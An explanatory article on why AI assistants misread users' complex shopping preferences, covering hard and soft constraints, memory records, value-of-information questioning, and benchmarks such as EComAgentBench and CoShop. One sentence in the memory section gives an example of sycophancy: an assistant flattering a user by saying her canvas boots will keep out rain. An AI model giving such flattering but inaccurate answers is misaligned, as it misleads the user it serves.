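# Why AI assistants misread complex user preferences, and how to elicit, record and test them

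## What a complex preference is and how an assistant uses it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a system that learned to write text from an enormous amount of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known assistants. People use them to choose products, plan trips and find recipes, and their makers have added personalisation features, which fit an answer to the person who asked.

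A user often wants several things at once. Some of these wishes are strong, others are mild, and some apply only on one occasion. Preference fidelity is how closely an assistant's output matches every part of the user's preference, taking into account how important each part is.

Ana, an invented shopper, wants hiking boots for a wet trip in May. They should cost at most $150, contain no leather and be brown if possible. She does not know that boots come in different widths. Some months ago she asked the same assistant about boots for her brother.

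### The parts of a preference

Every boot has attributes such as colour, weight and price, regardless of who is shopping. A preference is a condition that a user places on one or more attributes. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) draws this distinction using flight times, since every itinerary has a duration but only some travellers want a short one.

Ana's price ceiling and her ban on leather are hard constraints, conditions that every acceptable option has to meet. A boot that fails either one is ruled out, however good it is otherwise. Brown is a soft preference, which counts in a boot's favour but which Ana would give up for something better. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guest whose gluten sensitivity is a strict rule, while the choice between spaghetti, linguine and penne is still open.

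Many real conditions fall between hard and soft, so *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of shopping assistants, adds a "negotiable" category. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test built on shopping and travel tasks, scores how satisfied a shopper is when such a condition isn't met. One of its shoppers wants a protein powder free of dairy, gluten and genetically modified ingredients. A powder that fails only the last condition still leaves the shopper 4/10 satisfied. The same shopper asks for strawberry but will accept vanilla once the assistant explains that no suitable product comes in strawberry. A simulated user, a language model playing the shopper, reveals these preferences during the conversation. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), satisfied all of a shopper's preferences less than 30% of the time.

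Ana's wording alone does not show which kind of condition she has in mind. "No leather" from a vegan rules out suede trim too, and probably applies to bags and belts. From somebody whose last leather boots took two days to dry, it may apply only to this trip. The two readings differ in scope, meaning the person, occasion, subject and period to which a preference applies. A preference can still be true but not apply to the current request. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by pairing a situation where a stored preference should shape the reply with one where it should not. For example, when Ana asked about her brother's boots, her preferences did not cover his size or taste.

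Users state some conditions as plain facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of ChatGPT's memory, counts "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference because it makes local suggestions the relevant ones. Similarly, Ana mentions a "wet trip" and never asks for waterproof boots, but any sensible shop assistant would understand that she wants them.

Ana has no opinion about boot width because she does not know to consider it, but if she needs a wide boot and buys a narrower one, her feet will be sore by the first evening. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use hiking boots to make this point in *Beyond expert users*. The idea is older than language models. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argued in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* that consumers often lack well-defined preferences and construct them while choosing.

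### Filtering first, then weighing

Once the hard constraints are known, most boots drop out. The survivors differ in ways that pull against each other, since the lighter boot tends to cost more. A trade-off is the amount of one good thing that a person would give up for more of another, and the weighted-sum model is the standard way to write it down:

score(x) = w₁ × s₁(x) + w₂ × s₂(x) + … + wₙ × sₙ(x)

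Here x is an option that has passed every hard constraint. Each s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the option does on one attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and the weights add up to 1. The option with the highest total wins. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) call this the weighted additive rule in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*. They had people practise it on made-up job candidates rated on qualities such as leadership and creativity.

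Suppose two pairs of boots pass Ana's filter and differ only in weight and price. Price can be both kinds of condition, since Ana won't pay more than $150, and below that she still prefers to pay less. Boot A is light and costs close to $150, while boot B is heavier and cheaper.

| | Lightness score | Price score | Total if lightness weighs 0.7 and price 0.3 | Total if lightness weighs 0.3 and price 0.7 |
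|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Boot B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A's first total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. B wins if the weights are reversed. The facts about the boots are the same in both columns, so the weights decide the choice, and Ana has not stated them. There is no neutral default either, because at equal weights both boots score 0.65 and the tie is broken by something unrelated to Ana, perhaps the order of the search results.

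The assistant has to apply the filter before it calculates the weighted sum. A leather boot that scores 1.0 on lightness and 0.9 on price would total 0.97 with the first set of weights and 0.93 with the second, beating A and B both times despite failing the hard constraint. A weighted sum lets strength on one attribute make up for weakness on another, but nothing makes up for failing a hard constraint.

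When no option passes the filter, the procedure in *AWARE-US* (2026) relaxes conditions in an order that follows the user's priorities until something fits, then ranks the remaining options. To set the order, one version has a language model infer an importance score between 0 and 1 from the user's wording, so "I really can't go over $150" would presumably score higher than "around $150". Asking users for the numbers directly works badly. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that users struggle to interpret numeric weights and do not know which ones to pick.

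*Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) reviews evidence that the model often fits shoppers facing many products, who screen on a few features and then compare only the products that remain. In one study at MIT, people sorted 100 descriptions of vehicles by whether they would consider buying them. Most (87%) took less than eight seconds per vehicle, and 76% used a simple rule. But the rules were not always flat lists of must-haves. A buyer might consider either a hybrid that seats five or a sporty sedan that handles well, which no single set of filters can capture. People are also less likely to rely on such shortcuts when they have only a few options.

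People also don't always keep to the limits they state. Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988), in *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, ran an experiment in which people marked certain features as completely unacceptable, then often ignored those answers when judging whole products. An assistant should still not relax a limit on its own. A shopper who might stretch to $160 can say so when asked, and an assistant that quietly treats an allergy as flexible could do serious harm. The filter-and-sum model describes what the assistant needs to know better than it describes how Ana thinks.

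### How stored preferences reach the model

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. An assistant that remembers is a model plus surrounding software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. One of the harness's jobs is to assemble the context, the text the model receives when it writes an answer, including the conversation so far and anything the harness inserts. Memory is what the assistant keeps about a user from earlier conversations and can use in later ones.

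In most deployed assistants, that memory is ordinary text. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software keeps a list of statements about the user, such as that she is vegetarian. When a new conversation starts, the software pastes the list into the system context, a block of background text and instructions that comes before the user's words. The model then writes its reply based on both the system context and the user's question. Part of the paper's evidence is system prompts that outsiders extracted from the products, so details may differ between assistants.

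The companies' own descriptions are consistent with that picture, though they add a selection step. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, one per topic, that the user can open and edit. Searching old chats is a separate operation, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT draws on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that it looks for whatever is relevant to the reply. A user's emails and photos can exceed what Gemini 3 can read at once by orders of magnitude, so Google's software selects and condenses the pieces that seem to matter. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, calls this "context packing". Developers can also adjust the model itself to a user by further training, known as fine-tuning,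 which *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists with inserted text and retrieval as one of the main methods.

Inserting text takes few resources, and users can read and correct the result, but everything arrives in the same form. A preference record is the stored form of a preference, whether a sentence, a summary or a set of labelled fields. Ana's might read "does not want leather; budget $150; likes brown; asked about hiking boots for brother." The four entries look alike, and unless the record includes explicit labels, nothing marks the leather ban as binding or the last item as separate from Ana's own preferences.

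Stronger wording has a limited effect. Lee and colleagues point out that conditions in a prompt influence a model but don't guarantee that it complies, so even a "must" works more like a soft constraint. Their system checks hard constraints with a model checker, a program that tests a plan exhaustively against logical rules. It checks soft constraints with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

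How an assistant uses a memory also depends on the instructions that come with it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation over time, the prompt includes a summary of past conversations, with instructions to tailor responses and not to state directly that the model has the summary. A user therefore can't easily see which old remark shaped the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains two sets of instructions. Under the milder set, the model should use memories where relevant and not force in unrelated ones. Under the aggressive set, it may leave a memory out only when the memory is completely unrelated and including it would actively mislead. The note about Ana's brother would probably stay out of her answer under the milder instructions but could easily appear under the aggressive ones.

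An assistant can therefore give a stored note too little weight or too much. Over-personalisation means using a stored preference where it is irrelevant, out of date, unwelcome or harmful to accuracy. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests on messages to third parties that current models treat preferences as rules that apply everywhere. A related fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user in a way that makes the answer less accurate. For example, if Ana seems fond of her cheap canvas boots, a sycophantic assistant might tell her that they will keep out the rain.

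### Five steps from wish to answer

Between Ana's wish and the boots on her screen, an assistant takes five steps. Each can fail without the others failing.

| Step | What the assistant does | What can go wrong for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Finds out what she wants by asking, showing options or explaining | It asks about colour and never mentions width, so she orders boots that pinch. |
| Record | Stores her preferences for later use | It writes "prefers non-leather", which turns a firm limit into a mild liking. |
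| Retrieve | Selects the stored preferences that bear on the request and puts them in the context | It brings up the old question about her brother and searches in his size. |
| Apply | Uses those preferences to choose and to write the answer | It has the leather ban in its context and recommends a leather boot anyway. |
| Check | Compares the finished answer with each condition | It accepts a listed price of $145 and misses the $12 delivery charge. |

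Mistakes like these turn up in real products. Venkatachary's list of known problems at Google describes a user who buys heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother and then receives concert suggestions as if the user were the fan. Another user asks which socks to buy and hears only about athletic ones because a marathon is in the calendar. A third says he does not usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, adds the example of a parent whose hundreds of photographs from golf courses suggest a love of golf, when the parent goes because a son plays.

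The final answer seldom shows which step failed. If Ana gets a leather boot, the assistant may never have recorded the ban on leather, may have failed to retrieve it, or may have had it in the context and ignored it. Asking a better question would not fix the last fault, and keeping a better record would help little. To tell these faults apart, an evaluator has to look at the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The utilisation rate, the share of correctly remembered preferences that the assistant also acts on, isolates failures at the apply step. Evaluators usually mark the answer itself against a rubric, a list of separate checks. For Ana, they would check whether the boots cost $150 or less with delivery, contain no leather, keep water out and come in her size and width, and whether the assistant chose brown where it could.

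## Choosing what to ask the user

Once Ana has made her request, the assistant could show her a pair of boots straight away or first ask one of many possible questions. To decide whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop, it has to estimate how much an answer would help and weigh that against the effort of answering.

### How much an answer tells

The usual measure of a question is its expected information gain, which is how much the question should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the user. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the assistant gives each possible type of user a probability p, the entropy H is −Σ p × log₂ p. The assistant has to value the question before it hears the reply, so it averages over the possible answers:

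expected information gain = H now − Σ (probability of each answer × H after that answer)

Suppose the assistant has narrowed Ana down to four equally likely types, which have 2 bits of entropy. She cares most about either lightness or price, and she is going to either Scotland or Wales. Asking "Light boots or cheap ones?" splits the types into two pairs. Either answer leaves two types, which have 1 bit of entropy, so the question yields 1 bit of information.

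"Do you want light boots for Scotland?" separates one type from the other three. A yes, which has probability 1/4, identifies the user's type, while a no leaves three types, or 1.58 bits of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this question yields only 0.81 of the original 2 bits.

This arithmetic assumes that Ana's type fixes her answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters, using a game of guessing a famous person. The answers to "Is this person European?" and "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" are both hard to predict. But even someone who knew that the person was Elvis Presley would be unsure of the answer to the second question, so hearing it barely helps identify the person. The full formula subtracts this remaining uncertainty from the initial uncertainty about the answer. With the paper's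 illustrative numbers, the first question yields 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits and the second 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01.

### Whether the answer would change the choice

"Scotland or Wales?" also splits Ana's four types two and two, so the answer gives a full bit of information. The question is still useless, because both places are wet in May and the assistant would recommend the same boots for either.

Decision theorists have had a better measure since the 1960s, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants:

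value of a question = expected score of the best choice after the answer − expected score of the best choice now

In the earlier table, boots A score 0.75 if Ana puts lightness first and 0.55 if she puts price first. Boots B score 0.59 and 0.71. If both priorities are equally likely, the assistant can expect 0.65 from either pair without asking. If it asks "light or cheap?", it can choose the better pair for her answer and score 0.75 or 0.71, an average of 0.73.

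| Question | How it splits the four types | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light boots or cheap ones? | two and two | 1 bit | 0.08 |
| Scotland or Wales? | two and two | 1 bit | 0 |
| Light boots for Scotland? | one and three | 0.81 bits | 0.04 |

The third question carries less information than the second and is worth more.

Dong and colleagues then subtract a penalty from each question's value for the time and bother it causes the user. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive one. If the penalty is 0.05 per question, the assistant asks Ana about lightness and price and then recommends a pair. No question about her could be worth more than 0.08 here, because that is how much the assistant loses by choosing now instead of with full knowledge of her. This loss is the expected regret, which *Act or Clarify* (2026)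 uses to model when people ask and when they go ahead.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the stakes. With the same penalty per question, Dong and colleagues' system asked more when diagnosing an illness, where a right answer earned 10 points, than when guessing an animal for 1 point. Similarly, Ana's boot width will seldom change the recommendation, but when it does, asking about it saves her from boots that would hurt her feet.

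In their tests, which included shopping requests with details removed, asking a larger fixed number of questions helped up to a point, after which the penalty for asking outweighed the benefit. The value rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty was very high. In one guessing game it scored −0.96 points, when asking nothing would have scored 0, presumably because the system overestimated how much its questions would help. The rule's probabilities come from a language model, and Dong and colleagues found them less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

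*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that only tried to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the paper's value-based system but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, the value-based system satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked them about five times as often. All the users were simulated, and the system looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

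Letting a model think for longer was no substitute for asking the user questions. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few and seemed to use the extra effort to compose its answer.

### From prompted questions to calculated ones

The simplest way to get a language model to ask informative questions is to tell it to. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) and tried three forms of it with GPT-4. The model either invented example cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions.

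The experiment gave each of its 388 participants five minutes and assigned them one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or what a valid email address looks like. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead, and in the article task others labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers on new cases. The researchers measured how much probability it gave to the person's real answer and how quickly that probability rose.

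Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than self-written descriptions in all three subjects, though for the bread the study was too small to rule out chance. Open questions led to the best predictions for articles. For email addresses, the written descriptions led to slightly worse predictions than no information at all. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. People generally found answering questions at least as easy as writing a description, and often easier.

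GPT-4 chose those questions by its own judgement. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, handed the choice to Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that picks the experiment expected to tell the most. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate program keeps a large set of imagined readers, each with their own weights on the ten features, much like Ana's weights on lightness and price. It considers questions that compare two options, and assumes that a reader picks a over b with probability

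P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

A tie gives 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The program selects the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 puts it into words with example articles. After each reply, the program gives more weight to the imagined readers who would probably have given that reply.

About 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN predicted their choices better than GPT-4 working alone. Part of the benefit came from the explicit weights, since GPT-4 predicted less accurately from the same questions and answers. The wording also mattered, because people did much worse when they had to interpret the raw feature lists themselves. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions led to much better results than OPEN's comparisons.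 Free-text answers can contain much more information than a choice between two options, but OPEN could not use them.

Choudhury and colleagues later removed the fixed list of features. In their method, the model writes out possible answers or user profiles in ordinary language, and a program discards those that contradict earlier replies, then calculates which question would best narrow down the rest. In games of 20 Questions about animals, GPT-4o won 45% of the time when simply told to ask informative questions, and 70% when it saw the candidates and chose the best question itself. It won 93% when the program calculated the best question. Without the discarding step, it won only 25%, because it kept returning to animals that earlier answers had ruled out. The full method also improved film recommendations for simulated users. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o and may need less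 help.

### When requirements are scattered

Shopping is more complicated than a guessing game, which has one hidden answer and one way to find it. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, first released in June 2026) contains 662 tasks built from a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products, mostly electronics. Each task divides its requirements among the user's request, a stored profile that the assistant has to open, and answers that it gets only by asking. On average, the request contains six requirements, and the profile and the answers contain two each. The assistant has up to 100 steps and 10 questions, and must end by recommending one product.

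In one task, the shopper wants a wireless charger and describes its micro-USB socket as an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector". According to the profile, the charger should also be black and work with smartphones. If the assistant asks the right questions, it learns that the charger must have a rating of at least 3.5 stars and a USB connection. A simple script plays the shopper and gives a fixed answer when a question contains a trigger word such as "rating" or "stars". A recommendation is correct if it is the intended product or if an LLM judge finds that it meets every requirement.

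| Model | Questions per task | First question (0 = start, 1 = end) | Met: request | Met: profile | Met: only by asking | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 0.27 | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0 | 0.42 | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 19.5% |
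| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 57.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 46.4% |

Every model did better on the request than on the hidden requirements. Even within the request, models did worse when more requirements were only hinted at. Average accuracy was 51.8% with at most one such requirement and 27.2% with three or more. A longer list of requirements did not lower accuracy.

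GPT-5.4 questioned the shopper almost immediately in every task, while Opus 4.6 asked about one question every three tasks, usually halfway through. Yet they met nearly the same share of the requirements that only a question could reveal. Opus asked too few questions to uncover many of these requirements, so it must have met most of them by using other clues to find the right product. A charger that matches on colour, socket and phone model may well have the right rating too. The score therefore measures whether the product fits and gives little credit for finding out what the shopper required.

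Many early questions were also poor. In the charger task, GPT-5.4 asked five questions before its first search, and the first four revealed nothing. Two were about the socket, which the request had already described, and one was about the colour in the profile. The fifth asked what reviews should say about charging positions, and happened to prompt the answer about ratings. Before searching, an assistant doesn't know how the available products differ, so it can't tell which answers would change its choice.

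Du and colleagues add that almost every model read the profile but often failed to use it, so learning more would not have been enough. The script's fixed trigger words explain little, since they missed only 3.7% of 651 well-aimed questions. The early and late askers were different models, which weakens the comparison. Opus's scores are also lower because it ended 15% of its runs without a valid recommendation. A fairer test would make the same model ask early in some runs and late in others.

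### Training models to ask

Several groups now train models to ask better questions. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards questions that bring out information the model did not already have, while *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective ones. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a small model to question the user before a separate agent starts on a long research report. OpenAI's and Qwen's research products already include a clarifying step. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that asks first about a film's genre and decade, then about directors and tone, and finally about details such as special effects.

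All this works best if the user has an answer ready. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to help users who don't. Its simulated user has a tree of wishes, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat, and at first knows only the top one. The user can't answer "What kind of animal?", but a draft with a dog in it can make them realise that the animal should be a pet. The model earns a point for each wish it helps the user discover and loses up to a point for a long reply, so it can earn points with a draft, a set of options or a pointed question.

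Instructing a model to help users discover what they want had mixed results. Qwen3-8B offered options and improved. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score in drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Training worked better. In creative writing, Qwen scored 39.0% with instructions alone and 45.2% after training, with about a third less text. However, the simulator's rules guarantee that vague questions fail, so these numbers don't measure how often real people can't answer them.

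Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the conversation 8 out of 10 or higher, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. If each group had 25 people, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants praised the suggestions, but some found the options overwhelming.

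### How many questions people will answer

The value rule requires an estimate of how much each question burdens the user, and the evidence on people's patience is mostly old. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, paid crowd workers to find an assigned Amazon product by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". When the system corrected their mistakes without telling them, they answered 11.4 questions per product on average, with a median of 7. When it used their answers as given, the average rose to 21, and the share who stopped because they were tired rose from 14% to 34%.

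Participants in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) answered 15 questions on average. Those in *Learning to Ask* (2024) answered 9 but said they would be willing to answer 6. These people were looking for a specific product, and Zou and colleagues' workers needed only about seven seconds per question. An unpaid shopper with a vague idea would probably give up sooner, so these figures are best treated as upper limits. Comparable counts for today's chat assistants are hard to find.

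People also answer incorrectly. In Zou and colleagues' study, 12–17% of answers contradicted the product description. If 12% of answers were wrong and the mistakes were independent, there would be about a 59% chance of at least one mistake in seven answers. An assistant that permanently rules out products after every answer will therefore often eliminate the right one.

Users' patience with clarifying questions depends on the request and on the person. According to *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), people searching the web mostly engaged with a clarifying question when their query had many meanings, or when they had not noticed that it was ambiguous, for example because it left out their version of Windows. In the small first study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to being asked varied more between users than between tasks. *Training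 Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) builds such differences into its simulated users. Some want no questions, some want one at a time, and some want the agent to try first. An assistant could therefore store a user's willingness to answer questions like any other preference.

### Showing a draft instead

If Ana can easily correct a wrong guess, the assistant may not need to ask at all. A good guess saves her a question, and the assistant can learn as much from her objection to a bad one as from an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this by adding the value of a likely correction to the value of acting now. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, their system needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct the first answer than when it was final, while every other method needed more.

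For Ana, the assistant could show boots A and B side by side and note that A is lighter and B is cheaper. It would learn the same thing from her choice as from asking "light or cheap?", and she may then be finished shopping.

A draft is a poor substitute for a question when the action is hard to undo, as with a non-refundable booking, or when the draft takes a long time to produce. Kim and colleagues also cite research showing that people struggle to think beyond a polished first version. Drafts work worst when the user can't see the mistake. Ana can't tell from a screen that boots are too narrow for her, so she wouldn't know to correct the choice until she wore them. The assistant should ask about fit before it recommends anything, but it can show her two pairs to find out whether she prefers a lighter boot or a lower price.

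## Helping users who do not yet know what they want

Asking Ana about fit only works if she can answer. She has only ever bought shoes by length, so "What width do you need?" means little to her, and she would reply "normal, I suppose".

### Preferences that form during the choice

According to Bettman and colleagues, consumers construct preferences while choosing because they can process only so much information, and how they construct them depends on the task. Saracay and colleagues trace the same idea to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who asked in 1991 whether there is "anything in there" when we try to elicit people's values. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) describes people as building specific preferences from more basic values. Ana's basic value is to walk all day without pain. Once she knows that boots come in widths, she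 could build the specific preference "I need a wide boot" from that value.

Simon (2008) notes that people change their preferences while they are deciding, and repeats an older comparison of preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that people build them rather than uncover them. If this is right, an assistant that asks the same question in two ways may get two different answers, both sincere.

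In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson accepts that preference construction matters but argues that much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge an attribute or a trade-off in isolation, so they rely on whatever comparison is in front of them. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, he also holds that laboratory methods exaggerate the effect and that people have dormant preferences of their own. *Preference construction and preference stability* replies that people can construct stable preferences, and that Simonson never makes clear what an "inherent" preference is.

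Both sides could accept that Ana will fail the width question, but they differ on what the assistant is doing when it helps her. If she has a dormant preference, there is a right answer and the assistant's job is to uncover it. But if she forms her preference during the conversation, the assistant helps form it.

### Questions, examples and explanations

Economists sort product features into three types by what a buyer needs before she can judge them. Saracay and colleagues use these types to decide what an assistant should do about each feature.

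| Type of feature | What the user needs first | What brings out a preference | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing | A question | Her budget |
| Experience | To see or compare real options | An example | Whether she likes a high ankle |
| Credence | Knowledge about the product | An explanation | Boot width |

An example or an explanation can also bring out a search feature, but a question alone can't bring out the other two types. The economists treated the types as the same for every buyer, but Saracay and colleagues expected them to vary. For example, somebody who works in an outdoor shop can state her boot width as easily as her budget.

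Showing Ana an example wouldn't help either, because she can't judge width on a screen. The assistant has to explain first, then ask something she can answer from experience. It might tell her that boots of the same length come in different widths, and that narrow boots squeeze the foot on a long day while loose ones let it slide when she walks downhill. It could then ask whether her everyday shoes feel tight across the front.

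If she says they always do, the assistant can tell her she probably needs a wide fit, then check which boots come in one. If boot A comes only in a standard width and boot B also comes wide, B is the better choice however much she cares about lightness. If she can't tell, the assistant can ask for the width marked in a pair that fits her well, or suggest a shop where she can try boots on.

Saracay and colleagues tested the three types on 25 people, who imagined buying a sweater with an AI assistant's help. Each person answered questions about the same ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then answered again.

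Nobody could answer all ten questions directly. For help, 56% asked for only examples or only explanations, and 44% used both. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everyone. People mostly asked for explanations of a few technical features, such as shoulder style and whether the sweater had a belt or tie.

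The researchers recruited a small, mostly young sample by word of mouth. They counted anything a person typed after getting help as a formed preference. Nobody received or wore a sweater, so the study can't show whether people would have stood by what they typed. The study also had no comparison group that heard the question a second time without getting help.

Another weakness of the study is that it treated "I don't care" as a settled preference, which suggests that it undercounts the problem. Someone who doesn't know that narrow boots cause blisters may well say she doesn't care about width, and an assistant that accepts this will move on to colour.

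### A simulated shopper who learns

Saracay and colleagues built CoPref, a model of a user whose preferences grow during a conversation. The user has a target item, whose features determine the user's preferences. For example, if the target costs $34, the user wants to pay at most $40. At the start, the user is aware of only a few of these preferences, and becomes aware of another when the assistant mentions the relevant feature in the right way. If the assistant asks about an experience feature, the user answers "I don't know yet", but an example that describes the feature can bring the preference out.

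Many tests assume an expert user, who can answer every question from the start. The best strategy with such a user is to ask as many questions as possible.

CoShop is a shopping test with CoPref users. It has 100 simulated shoppers for each of three catalogues: H&M clothes, films and books. The assistant talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue, and writes a report recommending five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the report and the preferences formed so far. There are three measures:

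- State completeness is the share of the shopper's preferences that have formed by the end of the conversation.
- Agent recall is how often the target is among the five recommendations.
- Team accuracy is how often the shopper picks the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an average of 94.3% over the three catalogues when it received every preference at the start. Its team accuracy was 27.6% when it had to work with CoPref users. The clothing results give the cleanest comparison, because some models had technical failures on films and books even with full information.

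| Model (clothes only) | Accuracy: told everything | Accuracy: questions can reveal everything | Accuracy: CoPref user | Target among the five (CoPref) | Preferences formed (CoPref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% | 45% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% | 44% | 31% |
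| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% | 32% | 48% |

Averaged over the five models, accuracy falls from 94% to 64% when the assistant has to hold a conversation, even with a shopper who can answer any question. It falls to 39% when the shopper needs an example or an explanation for some features. So a little under half of the total loss comes from preferences the shopper hasn't formed, and the rest comes from the difficulty of finding out what the shopper already knows.

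No model elicited more than 54% of shoppers' preferences in any catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini reached that figure for clothes, but GPT-5.2 was more accurate despite eliciting fewer preferences, perhaps because it searched far more of the catalogue. In 9 of GPT-5.2's 100 clothing conversations, the report included the target but the shopper chose something else. When the researchers gave shoppers complete descriptions and all of their preferences, the shoppers picked the target more often than the models' top recommendations matched it.

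GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after only two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask the shopper to confirm something already stated. One shopper wanted a plain black T-shirt with a crew neck. When a floral design came up, GPT-5.2 asked in a single message whether the shopper still wanted the crew neck, the short sleeves, the size, the price and four other things. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and the model repeated what it had already said.

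All five models asked questions and showed items, but none volunteered explanations, although their instructions described the three kinds of feature and when to explain.

Saracay and colleagues then replaced the models' descriptions of example items with automatic ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of preferences formed rose from 44% to 61% on average, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. The model's abilities hadn't changed, so it had already been choosing useful examples but leaving useful features out of its descriptions. Access to the shopper's purchase history didn't help.

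### What the simulation takes for granted

The gain from fuller descriptions is probably overstated, because a CoPref user takes in every feature the assistant mentions, and a single mention in the right form is enough to create a preference. H&M items have up to 77 features. A person who received all of them for each dress would skim and might miss the one that mattered. The result supports mentioning a few features the user hasn't considered, rather than listing every feature.

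The finding about explanations also needs care, because CoShop counted an explanation only if it ran to at least a paragraph about one feature and covered the value the shopper turned out to want. But the instructions told the models to keep messages brief and to "briefly explain" unfamiliar features. A model that explained boot width to Ana in two good sentences would have scored nothing. The models could also explain when asked. In two sample conversations, one with GPT-5.2 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shopper asked about fabrics, the model described several, and the shopper settled on cotton. But the models didn't explain features unprompted, which is still a serious fault because Ana won't ask about a feature she has never heard of.

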